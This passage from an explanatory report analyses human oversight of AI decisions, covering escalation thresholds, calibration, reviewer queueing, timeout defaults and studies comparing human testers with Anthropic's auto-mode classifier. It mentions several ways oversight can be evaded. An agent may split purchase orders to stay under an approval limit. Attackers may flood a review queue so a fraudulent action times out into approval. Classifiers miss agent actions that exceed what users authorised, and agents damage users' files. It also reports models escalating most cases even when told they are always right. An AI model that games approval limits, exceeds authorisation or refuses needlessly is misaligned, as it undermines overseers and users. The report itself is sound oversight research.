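The cost assigned to asking a person should change with the workload. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that the classical theory assumes a fixed cost and an immediate answer. Its model adds congestion among the human reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) recalculates the cost from the length of the queue and proves that it never falls as the queue grows. When the queue is long, the software should therefore keep some cases that it would have escalated on a quiet day.

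Wang and Rachev tested this in a simulation of content moderation with ten cases a minute and five reviewers. The average cost was 58.37 units with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with one that adjusted to the queue, and 26.05 with one that also adjusted to changes in the software's reliability. The comparison may be unfair to the fixed threshold, which apparently left the reviewers almost idle. Its average queue was only 0.22 cases, while 40.85% of cases counted as severe errors by the paper's measure. A better fixed threshold might have removed much of the difference in cost.

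A shadow price can also lower standards when risky drafts are more common. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and also repairs the errors it missed. In its numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the team gets busier. The best policy then changes from reviewing drafts with at least a 10.6% risk of error to reviewing only those above 32.9%. The confidence threshold falls from 89.4% to 67.1%, so many drafts that would ordinarily be checked go through without review.

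Lonkar would not let the standard fall that far. In Lonkar's framework, the owner of the process decides before testing on a maximum rate for each critical kind of error and the share of cases that reviewers can handle. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. A marketplace would then have to hire reviewers, accept less business or hold payments for longer. Fixed limits are better for irreversible decisions, but for small refunds it makes sense to let the price rise and accept a few more errors during a busy hour.

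*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many escalations it creates. If the error rate of the marketplace's reviewers rose from 2% to 4% on a heavy day, a review would cost $10 more, even if the price of their time stayed the same, and the threshold would fall from 95% to 93%.

An operator can also make better use of the people it has. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) estimate how likely each analyst is to err on each case, then assign cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. In fraud-detection tests, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the result shows what the method could gain if real analysts' errors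 were as predictable.

### Calibration

All these calculations depend on *p*, which the software has to estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 97% of the cases where it estimates a 97% chance of being right.

Suppose the threshold is 96.6% and the software reports 97% confidence in a group of cases but is right in only 90% of them. Its rulings take effect without review and lose an average of $50 each, when a review would have cost $17. If the software instead reports 95% confidence in a case when the true figure is 99%, the operator spends $17 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost. Confidence that is three points too high has the same effect as lowering the threshold by three points.

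An operator can check calibration by grouping past rulings by score and counting how many in each group were right. Each score has to apply to the whole ruling, as Lonkar points out for financial documents. If a ruling depends on five facts and the software is 99% likely to be right about each, independently of the others, it has only a 95.1% chance of getting all five right. Each fact would pass a threshold of 96.6%, but the ruling would not, so it should go to a person.

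Besides being calibrated, the scores also have to differ between the cases the software gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Software that is right in 97% of cases and gives every case a score of 97% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to escalate. A threshold of 96.6% would send reviewers none of the 100,000 cases, and a threshold of 99% would send them all.

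If the scores are biased in a known way, the operator can correct them or adjust the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A marketplace could set a higher threshold for suspensions than for refunds if its software's scores are too high only for suspensions. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) picks its threshold by testing on cases held back from training, using the cost of a missed error and the cost of reviewers' time at their hourly rate. This avoids relying on the formula, but works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

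The evidence is hard to collect because the operator mostly learns the right answer in cases that people have reviewed, which are the ones with low scores. To check the high scores, it has to send reviewers a random sample of rulings that the software would normally execute alone. Under Lonkar's formula for the sample size, the operator needs 299 independent cases with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The larger sample would occupy the marketplace's human tier for three days. Disputes involving the same seller may also share a cause, and they would then provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated disputes.

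A second AI model could reduce the number of human checks. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to test whether a population of items meets a standard, using an AI judge for some items and people for others. In its benchmark example, this reduced costs by up to 36.37% compared with the cheaper of using only people or only the AI judge. The savings were greatest when the cost of human review was moderate. The method treats human answers as correct, so it can't correct for reviewers' mistakes.

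Calibration can also degrade. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the software occasionally enters a period in which the same score means twice the expected loss. Their best policy escalates more cases during these periods, unless the extra cost of congestion outweighs the extra risk. It reduced severe errors to 2.54%, from 4.65% under a policy that considered only the queue. However, the simulation assumes the operator always knows when reliability has changed, while a real operator would have to detect the change first.

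### Whether language models follow the rule

An operator might skip calculating a threshold and let the language model decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. All four tasks used records of real decisions.

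After making a prediction, a model had to choose between acting on it and escalating to a person. A model might rarely escalate because it estimates that its predictions are almost always right, or because it acts even when it estimates that they are often wrong. To separate these explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. For example, they might tell a model that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

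They varied the stated accuracy to see how a model's escalation rate changed. They fitted a line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold. Then they withheld the figure, so that the model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If it escalated 30% of cases without the figure, and also 30% when told that its accuracy was 85%, they would infer that its own estimate was 85%.

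The thresholds varied widely, even between models from the same company:

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% |
| GPT-5 | mini | 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B | 85% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were always right. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than GPT-5-nano, so size did not predict caution. No threshold in the table is wrong in itself, because the models had not yet been told what errors and escalations cost. In the hypothetical marketplace, though, a model that acts at 56% would accept an expected loss of $220 to avoid a $17 review.

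The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. They overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of Wikipedia comments. Self-estimates were also largely unrelated to thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimates but still escalated most cases.

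DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. They told models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes the right threshold 75%, and counted how often the models made the better choice. Qwen3.5-9B did so 62.0% of the time at first. Stating the costs raised this only to 63.9%, and letting the model reason at length before answering left it at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, stating the costs alone raised the rate from 64.7% to 75.8%, and adding more reasoning raised it to 87.1%.

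Training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that start from the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases in every test, including the film task, which was not part of its training. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, the model was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

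So the training taught the model to apply the rule, but not to judge its own accuracy. This kind of training can't give an operator a reliable accuracy figure, and an operator who already has one can compare it with the threshold in a line of ordinary code, without a language model. It is safer to keep the threshold in the routing rule, where people can read and change it, and to estimate *p* from past cases. The experiment covered only yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs, and a newer model would need its own test. Still, the differences within model families suggest that even switching to another model in the same family could abruptly change the escalation rate.

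### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each case separately, so it cannot distinguish scattered errors from errors that occur together. Software that gets one ruling in a hundred wrong has the same average accuracy as software that gets everything wrong one day in a hundred, but the second could empty the marketplace.

It also requires a price for every loss. Wang and Rachev convert everything into expected monetary loss, including penalties and customers who leave. This is feasible for a late refund but much harder for the sale of a list of empty houses, because nobody knows how many burglaries will follow. Lonkar's limits on particular kinds of error help here because a good average elsewhere cannot compensate for exceeding a limit, but someone still has to judge what error rate is tolerable.

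Even when a loss has a price, the threshold depends on whose loss the operator counts. A wrongful suspension might cost a seller $500 in sales and the operator $50 in fees and complaints. With the same costs for review and delay and the same 2% reviewer error, the formula gives a threshold of 96.6% if the operator counts the seller's loss and 84% if it counts only its own. A suspension with a 90% chance of being right would therefore be reviewed under the first threshold but not under the second.

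Finally, *p* has a clear meaning only if people agree on what counts as a right answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats the correct label for an action as a spread of opinions among reviewers. If three reviewers out of five would call a market report worthless, a refund is right according to three of them and wrong according to two, and better calibration can't resolve the disagreement. In a side test by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. That may be reasonable caution, but sending such a case to a single reviewer just makes one person's opinion the official answer. Lonkar recommends recording the conflicting judgements and marking the case as ambiguous. If an operator did that with disputes, the kinds of case that were repeatedly marked ambiguous would show where its rules need more work.

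## Whether reviewers can keep up

A threshold determines which cases the operator escalates. Whether reviewers decide these cases in time depends on how fast cases arrive, how long each review takes and how many reviewers are on duty. Queueing theory relates these quantities to how long cases wait.

### From arrivals to waiting time

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that reach the human tier in an hour. The hypothetical marketplace escalates 1,000 cases a day, so λ is 41.7. A review takes six minutes on average, so one reviewer finishes μ = 10 cases an hour. With *n* = 5 reviewers on duty, the team can finish *n*μ = 50. Utilisation, ρ, is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the team can do it:

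ρ = λ/(*n*μ) = 41.7/50 = 83%.

A queue can form even when reviewers can do 50 cases an hour and get only 41.7, because cases arrive at uneven intervals and some reviews take much longer than six minutes. Twelve cases may come in ten minutes after a spell in which two reviewers had nothing to do, and the team cannot recover the idle time.

The standard formula for the wait with several reviewers is named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It assumes that cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that all cases wait in one line for the next free reviewer. Let *a* = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers at work, here 4.17. The probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy, known as the Erlang C probability, is

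*C* = *B*/(*A* + *B*),

where *A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! and *B* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!)/(1 − ρ). The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For the marketplace, *A* is 38.5 and *B* is 62.8, so *C* is 62%. The mean wait before a review starts, *T*, is

*T* = *C*/(*n*μ − λ).

The denominator is the team's spare capacity, 8.33 cases an hour. Dividing 0.62 by 8.33 gives an average wait of 0.074 hours, or about 4.5 minutes. Including the review, a case gets its ruling an average of about 10.5 minutes after it arrives.

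By Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the mean wait, which here is 41.7 × 0.074, or about three cases. The law doesn't depend on Erlang's assumptions and holds for any queue that is stable over time. An operator can therefore use it to check the wait shown on a dashboard. If 20 cases are waiting on average and 48 arrive each hour, the mean wait is about 25 minutes.

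### Why the threshold depends on the staff

Once reviewers are busy, small changes in the escalation rate have large effects on the mean wait. The table gives this wait under Erlang's formula for the same 100,000 daily decisions.

| Escalation rate | Cases an hour | Utilisation, five reviewers | Mean wait, five reviewers | Mean wait, six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 41.7 | 83% | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
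| 1.10% | 45.8 | 92% | 12 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 1.15% | 47.9 | 96% | 26 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 1.20% | 50.0 | 100% | grows without limit | 3.5 minutes |

Moving from 1% to 1.15% adds 15% to the work but makes the wait almost six times as long, because spare capacity falls from 8.3 cases an hour to 2.1. At 1.2%, cases arrive as fast as the team can review them. The team could then keep up only if it were never idle, but it will sometimes be idle by chance, so the queue grows without limit.

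The formula based on the costs of error gave a threshold of 96.6%, and in that example 1,500 cases a day, or 62.5 an hour, fell below it. Six reviewers can finish only 60 an hour. Seven can keep up, with a mean wait of 5.6 minutes, so an operator that adopts this threshold needs seven reviewers on duty at all hours. If it has only five, it has to lower the threshold, and the price on reviewer time from the earlier calculation is one way to work out by how much.

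The time a case takes also affects the threshold, because the threshold formula includes a cost for delay. Suppose the $2 used there was the cost of the 10.5 minutes that a case takes at an escalation rate of 1%. At 1.15%, a case takes 32 minutes, which costs about $6 at the same price per minute, and the threshold falls from 96.6% to 95.8%. A lower threshold sends fewer cases to reviewers, which shortens the wait again. The operator therefore has to find a threshold and a staffing level that are consistent with each other.

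Five reviewers at $50 an hour cost $6,000 a day, of which 1,000 reviews at $5 each account for $5,000. The other $1,000 pays for idle time, which keeps the wait under five minutes. A sixth reviewer would cost another $1,200 a day. At an escalation rate of 1%, adding one would save about 57 hours of waiting a day across all cases, which is worthwhile only if delaying a case by an hour costs more than about $21. At 1.15%, it would save almost 450 hours a day, and the break-even cost would fall to about $2.70.

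A short surge can leave a backlog that lasts for hours. If escalations triple for one hour, 125 cases arrive and the team finishes 50, leaving 75 waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, the team reduces the backlog by only 8.33 cases an hour, so clearing it takes about nine hours. If reviewers take cases in order, the last case to arrive during the surge waits about an hour and a half. Over the ten hours, some 500 cases wait an average of 45 minutes longer than they otherwise would. Calling in a sixth reviewer after the first hour would cut the recovery to about four hours.

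Wang and Rachev prove a limit on how much adjusting the threshold can help. In their model, the software may handle more cases without review when the queue is long, but the operator sets a ceiling on the risk it may take, and cases that exceed the ceiling must go to a person. If the long-run average number of these cases is greater than the team's capacity, every possible policy either lets the queue grow without limit or breaks the ceiling. The average includes periods when the software is less reliable than usual. Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 such cases a day on nine days out of ten and 4,000 on the tenth. The average is 1,300 a day, and five reviewers can do 1,200, so the system fails even though the reviewers can keep up on nine days out of ten. With 2,500 cases on the bad day, the average is 1,150 and the queue is stable, but each bad day leaves 1,300 extra cases, which take six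 and a half ordinary days to clear.

How the operator divides its reviewers matters almost as much as how many it has. The 4.5-minute wait holds only if any reviewer can take any case. If each of the five handled only one kind of dispute, with its own queue and the same 83% utilisation, the mean wait would be 30 minutes, because cases could pile up for one specialist while another was idle. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the scarce resource is often a small group of senior people, so counting every reviewer on the payroll may greatly overstate the capacity for difficult cases.

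### When the wait is longer than the case allows

Whether 26 minutes is too long depends on the decision that is waiting. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) accounts for this in a design for controlling AI agents that act through software tools. The designer writes each rule in a form that software can check. For every rule that escalates a decision to a person, the designer must also specify a reversibility window and what happens if nobody decides within it. Besanson uses the same Erlang model to show that the expected wait must be shorter than the window, because otherwise a person is nominally in charge but arrives too late to change anything.

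The main example is an agent that places purchase orders for a company. If an order is for €50,000 or more, the software holds it and sends it to a group of procurement managers. They can approve, deny or change it, and the software checks a changed order again before placing it. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the software denies the order. Besanson treats the €50,000 threshold and the 600-second limit as choices for the company, its lawyers and the manager responsible for purchasing.

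When the expected wait exceeds the window, Besanson offers four remedies:

- add reviewers;
- change the condition that triggers an escalation;
- block the whole class of action, so that it never reaches the queue;
- deny whatever nobody reviews in time.

Besanson recommends "tightening" the trigger, but also points out that a tighter trigger sends more cases to the queue and lengthens the wait. Tightening can help if it alerts managers earlier, for example when the agent requests a quote instead of when it places the order, because they then have more time. Lowering the limit without alerting them earlier makes things worse. In Besanson's simulation, which draws order sizes from a fixed distribution, about 27 orders in 1,000 reach €50,000. About 88 would reach a limit of €25,000, and about six would reach €100,000. A company with too few managers would need the higher limit, and would have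 to accept that nobody reviews an order for €80,000.

Besanson also suggests telling the agent about the rules while it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. This can shorten waits more than hiring can. If the marketplace were getting 50 escalations an hour, a sixth reviewer would cut the mean wait to 3.5 minutes, while halving the escalations would cut it to about 19 seconds with the original five. However, an agent told about the limit can also split its orders to stay under it, so the operator would have to check whether large purchases had fallen along with escalations.

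Comparing the window with the average wait is too lenient, because the review also has to fit into the window and the average hides the slow cases. Besanson's simulation has two reviewers who average six minutes per case and are busy about 42% of the time. By Erlang's formula, the mean wait is about 77 seconds, far below the 600-second window. Yet if review times vary as the model assumes, roughly a quarter of the orders would still have no decision when the window closes, and the software would deny them. More staff would help only a little, since 19% of reviews would take longer than the window even if every case started immediately. In the busier marketplace, about 41% of cases would miss the same deadline. A better condition is that reviewers decide a stated share of cases, such as 95%, within the window. With reviews averaging six minutes and no queue, that requires a window of 18 minutes.

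The simulation gives little evidence about overload because its reviewers were busy only 42% of the time, far below the level at which queues become dangerous. The curve for busier reviewers comes from the formula. Besanson ran 1,000 orders 50 times and reports that no order above the limit went through without approval, as long as the software recognised every such order, and that about 160 orders per run were escalated. That escalation rate is still a useful warning, because at 16% the marketplace would send people 16,000 cases a day and need at least 67 reviewers on duty.

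A sample specification in the paper also shows how easily staffing can go wrong. It sends orders from new suppliers to a separate group of one person, who needs 30 minutes for each and so can review two an hour. In the simulation, new suppliers cause most of the escalations, about seven an hour if the stated utilisation is right, which is three and a half times what that person could handle. The problem doesn't appear in the simulation because the simulation assumes two reviewers who take six minutes for every case.

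### Denial on timeout

Besanson insists that an escalated action must fail if no reviewer reaches it in time. If the software approved it instead, escalation would have no effect when reviewers were overloaded. Besanson argues that this would defeat the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires. It would also allow an obvious attack, which is to flood the queue with trivial cases and then submit the fraudulent one.

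The argument is convincing for purchase orders because denial leaves the money where it is. The company may lose a discount or get its goods late, but it can usually place the order again the next morning. In a marketplace, the action awaiting approval may be the protective one. Suppose software proposes to freeze a payment it suspects is fraudulent, but a person must approve the freeze. Denial on timeout then lets the payment go through. If the software had instead asked for permission to release the payment, denial would have kept the money in escrow. Whether the rule protects the client therefore depends only on how the request is phrased.

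An operator should therefore choose the timeout rule by comparing the expected cost of each outcome. In an earlier example, wrongly freezing a payment for an hour cost the seller $20, and releasing a fraudulent one cost the client $500. If the software estimates a 30% chance of fraud, releasing the payment has an expected cost of $150 and freezing it $14. Freezing is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above about 4%. For most suspected frauds, the sensible default is to approve the freeze, also because a person can still lift it later.

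Freezing by default can also be abused. A seller who wants to harm a competitor could file many complaints at a busy hour, so that the marketplace freezes the competitor's payments before anyone reviews them. The cost of a freeze grows with time, so an estimate based on one hour may be far too low after two days. A freeze that starts because no reviewer was available therefore needs its own deadline. When the deadline passes, the case should move to the front of the queue, or the operator should switch to a milder measure, such as letting the frozen seller trade up to a small limit.

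Appeals raise the same issue. If a marketplace wrongly suspends a seller and denies every appeal it fails to read in time, the seller stays suspended because the marketplace is short of staff. Besanson's procurement managers work from nine to six on weekdays. Someone is on call at other times, and orders are denied if that person is unavailable. A company can accept this for its own orders, but it is much harder to justify to a seller whose appeal was denied because no one was available to read it on a Saturday night.

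When an escalated case times out, software decides the outcome, whatever the default is. If an operator escalates 1,000 cases a day and 400 expire in the queue, people decided only 600, and reporting all 1,000 as human decisions is wrong. The operator should count timeouts separately. A rising number of them is a sign that the escalation threshold now sends reviewers more cases than they can handle.

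### Capping the work that reviewers accept

An operator can limit how much work reviewers do in a day and decide openly what happens to the rest, instead of letting cases expire. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI has made it easy to write long submissions that a person has to read. Its starting point is that the number of submissions times the review time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. If it does, some submissions go unread or all of them are read more superficially.

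Naito's cap applies to the hours that reviewers actually spend. An institution might set it at 100 hours a week, below the workload at which its records show that errors begin to rise. A case counts as finished only after a review of the required depth, and unfinished cases carry over to the next period. If the cases are harder than the institution expected, reviewers finish fewer of them but stay within the cap, because it limits hours rather than cases.

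The marketplace's five reviewers are on duty for a total of 120 hours a day, and an ordinary day's 1,000 cases take 100 of those hours. Suppose the operator sets the cap at 110 hours. On a day with 1,300 cases, reviewers finish 1,100 and carry over 200. On each ordinary day after that, they have ten spare hours, enough for 100 old cases, so they clear the backlog in two days.

Naito proves that review time never exceeds the cap, but also that the backlog grows without limit if the admitted work exceeds the cap on average. The institution therefore also has to control admission to keep waits bounded. In Naito's design, a submission goes straight into the queue if its author has a verified identity and some allowance left for the period, and the submission is not unusually burdensome. Software estimates the burden by counting features such as pages, claims and references, without judging the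 content.

Everything else has to meet an extra requirement before it joins the queue. Naito's example is a wait in person at an office that checks identity, lasting perhaps two hours multiplied by the ratio of the estimated burden to the limit. A submission at eight times the limit would require 16 hours. The requirement is time rather than money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. Each submission needs its own wait because AI can copy submissions for almost nothing. Naito presents this only as proof that such a mechanism is possible and hopes for a less burdensome one. If keeping the work below the cap would require unreasonable waits, the remaining options are quotas, lotteries or a growing backlog.

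Each submission keeps its legal filing date even if it is admitted later, so a patent applicant does not lose priority to a rival during the wait. Urgent proceedings get an exemption or a priority lane, depending on their formal type. A marketplace could likewise record when a buyer filed a dispute, stop counting time toward the refund deadline at that moment, and review suspensions before complaints about quality.

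The design suits disputes better than other escalations. An owner whose agents file thousands of complaints chose to use the reviewers' time, and giving each owner, for example, ten free disputes a day would limit that. But a seller suspended by software did not ask for a review, and charging the seller for one would be unfair. For cases that the routing rule escalates by itself, the operator has to reduce the work at its source. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level, and requiring the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. A company can easily pause its own agents, but a marketplace that pauses its customers' agents makes those customers suffer for its staff shortage.

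Naito also shows why hiring alone may not work for long. The marketplace can handle 20% more cases than it now gets. If escalations grow by 30% a year, it will reach its limit in about eight months, and doubling the number of reviewers will postpone that by only 2.6 years. Limits on how many cases each owner may file work for longer because they slow that growth.

In a simulation with 100,000 random combinations of assumptions, Naito's full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. That result depends heavily on the measure of burden. If submitters learn to get around the measure within about six years, the design does better in fewer than half of the combinations. Nobody has tried the design, and Naito chose the ranges for several assumptions without data. Even with the design, half of the demand in the median case exceeded capacity after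 ten years, so the institution would still have to delay or turn away that work.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Erlang's formula assumes that cases arrive independently. In an agent economy they often won't, since a single software fault can make a thousand copies of an agent misbehave in the same minute. People using AI seem to have caused a similar surge at the Japan Patent Office. Naito reports that the office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. If the marketplace's caseload rose by the same factor for a month, it would end the month with about 46,500 unreviewed cases. Clearing them with its spare capacity of 200 a day would take nearly eight months. A reviewer may be able to settle many cases with a common cause in one ruling, but only if the system groups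 them.

The assumption about review times can also be wrong. For a single reviewer, Bartolucci and Vivo use a formula in which the mean wait is the product of three factors:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × the mean review time.

Here *v* measures how much review times vary, as their variance divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 under Erlang's assumption. If 90% of the marketplace's cases take three minutes and 10% take 33, the mean is still six minutes, but *v* is 2.25, which makes the middle factor 1.6 instead of 1. If the same correction is roughly right for five reviewers, the mean wait rises from 4.5 minutes to about seven. A similar correction for irregular arrivals could easily double that wait.

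Improving the routing rule will probably reduce escalations by more than it reduces the reviewers' work, because the needless escalations it stops are likely to be easy ones. If it stops 300 a day that took three minutes each, escalations drop by 30%, but the reviewers' work drops by only 15%, and the average remaining case takes 7.3 minutes. An operator that cut its staff by 30% to match would be overloaded, so it should plan staffing by hours of review rather than number of cases.

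Giving reviewers AI assistance can have the same effect. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes one hour by hand. With an AI draft, it usually takes half an hour to check, but occasionally an error slips through and the task takes much longer because someone has to repair the damage. The average is 51 minutes. If one task arrives every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI drafts, because the rare long repairs hold up everything behind them. The assistance shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the saving in average time then matters more than the delays from repairs. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has a single queue and uses no data from a real team.

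Reviewers do other things besides reviewing. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates programmers who supervise AI agents, approve designs and resolve escalations, and who write code in whatever time remains. Their hours therefore limit how many agents they can supervise. In the marketplace, ten minutes an hour for breaks, notes and training would reduce the team's capacity from 50 cases an hour to 41.7, which is exactly the rate at which cases arrive.

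Finally, the formula treats the speed of a review as fixed, but tired reviewers may slow down or speed up. If the average review took seven minutes instead of six, the mean wait would rise from 4.5 minutes to 47. If reviewers under pressure spent only five minutes on each case, the mean wait would fall to 1.2 minutes. A manager who watched only the queue would see an improvement, even if reviewers had stopped opening the evidence to save that minute.

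## How reliably people review what reaches them

A reviewer who approves every case after a glance keeps the queue short but corrects nothing, so the operator needs to know how likely reviewers are to notice the software's errors. Suppose the software's draft rulings are wrong in 100 of the marketplace's 1,000 daily escalations. At $7 per case for labour and delay, as in the earlier example, the reviews cost $7,000 a day. If reviewers catch 60 of the errors, each correction costs about $117, well below the $500 cost of a wrong ruling. If they catch 14, each correction costs $500 and the operator only breaks even, before counting any correct rulings that reviewers wrongly overturned.

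Two experiments published in August 2026 produced catch rates close to these figures. In both, people approved or refused AI agents' actions, but under very different conditions.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the lower rate. Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software, can also run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user has to approve each command that needs permission. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier blocks actions it judges dangerous and lets the rest run. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user.

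The study hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

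Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%, and those are the ones a human reviewer is there to catch. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

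In actual use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This isn't enough to conclude that they review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let practically any command run without a prompt.

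Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its post does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether the few who caught the dangerous one were attentive or just refused a lot.

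The experiment also tested people under only one arrangement, with no comparison group that had fewer prompts, more time or better evidence, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The results also can't separate tiredness from learning. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, whereas a marketplace reviewer who finds an error in every tenth case has reason to keep looking. The 13.6% is therefore a warning about routine approval of coding commands, not an estimate for payment disputes. An operator would have to measure its own reviewers, for example by planting cases with known answers.

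The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

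In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and says it should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The programmer Simon Willison makes a similar point about the later experiment, in which the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

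### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations. Automation bias differs from approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, so sending a reviewer fewer cases may reduce her fatigue without making her more sceptical of the first case of the day. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue can explain only a small part of what they missed.

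*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Three others that used experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

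Professionals who answer for their decisions may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers, but expertise does not remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

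Approval fatigue is hard to tell apart from other reasons for approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters for any design that learns from past decisions. For example, the component Blycha and colleagues have in mind would propose a standing clause for acts that a person always approves. If she approved them because she was in a hurry, the clause would give lasting permission based on hurried decisions.

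People also respond to too many approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging their users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of the cases, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. All the reports involve damage, so they do not show how often automatic approval causes it.

### When reviewers disagree or tire

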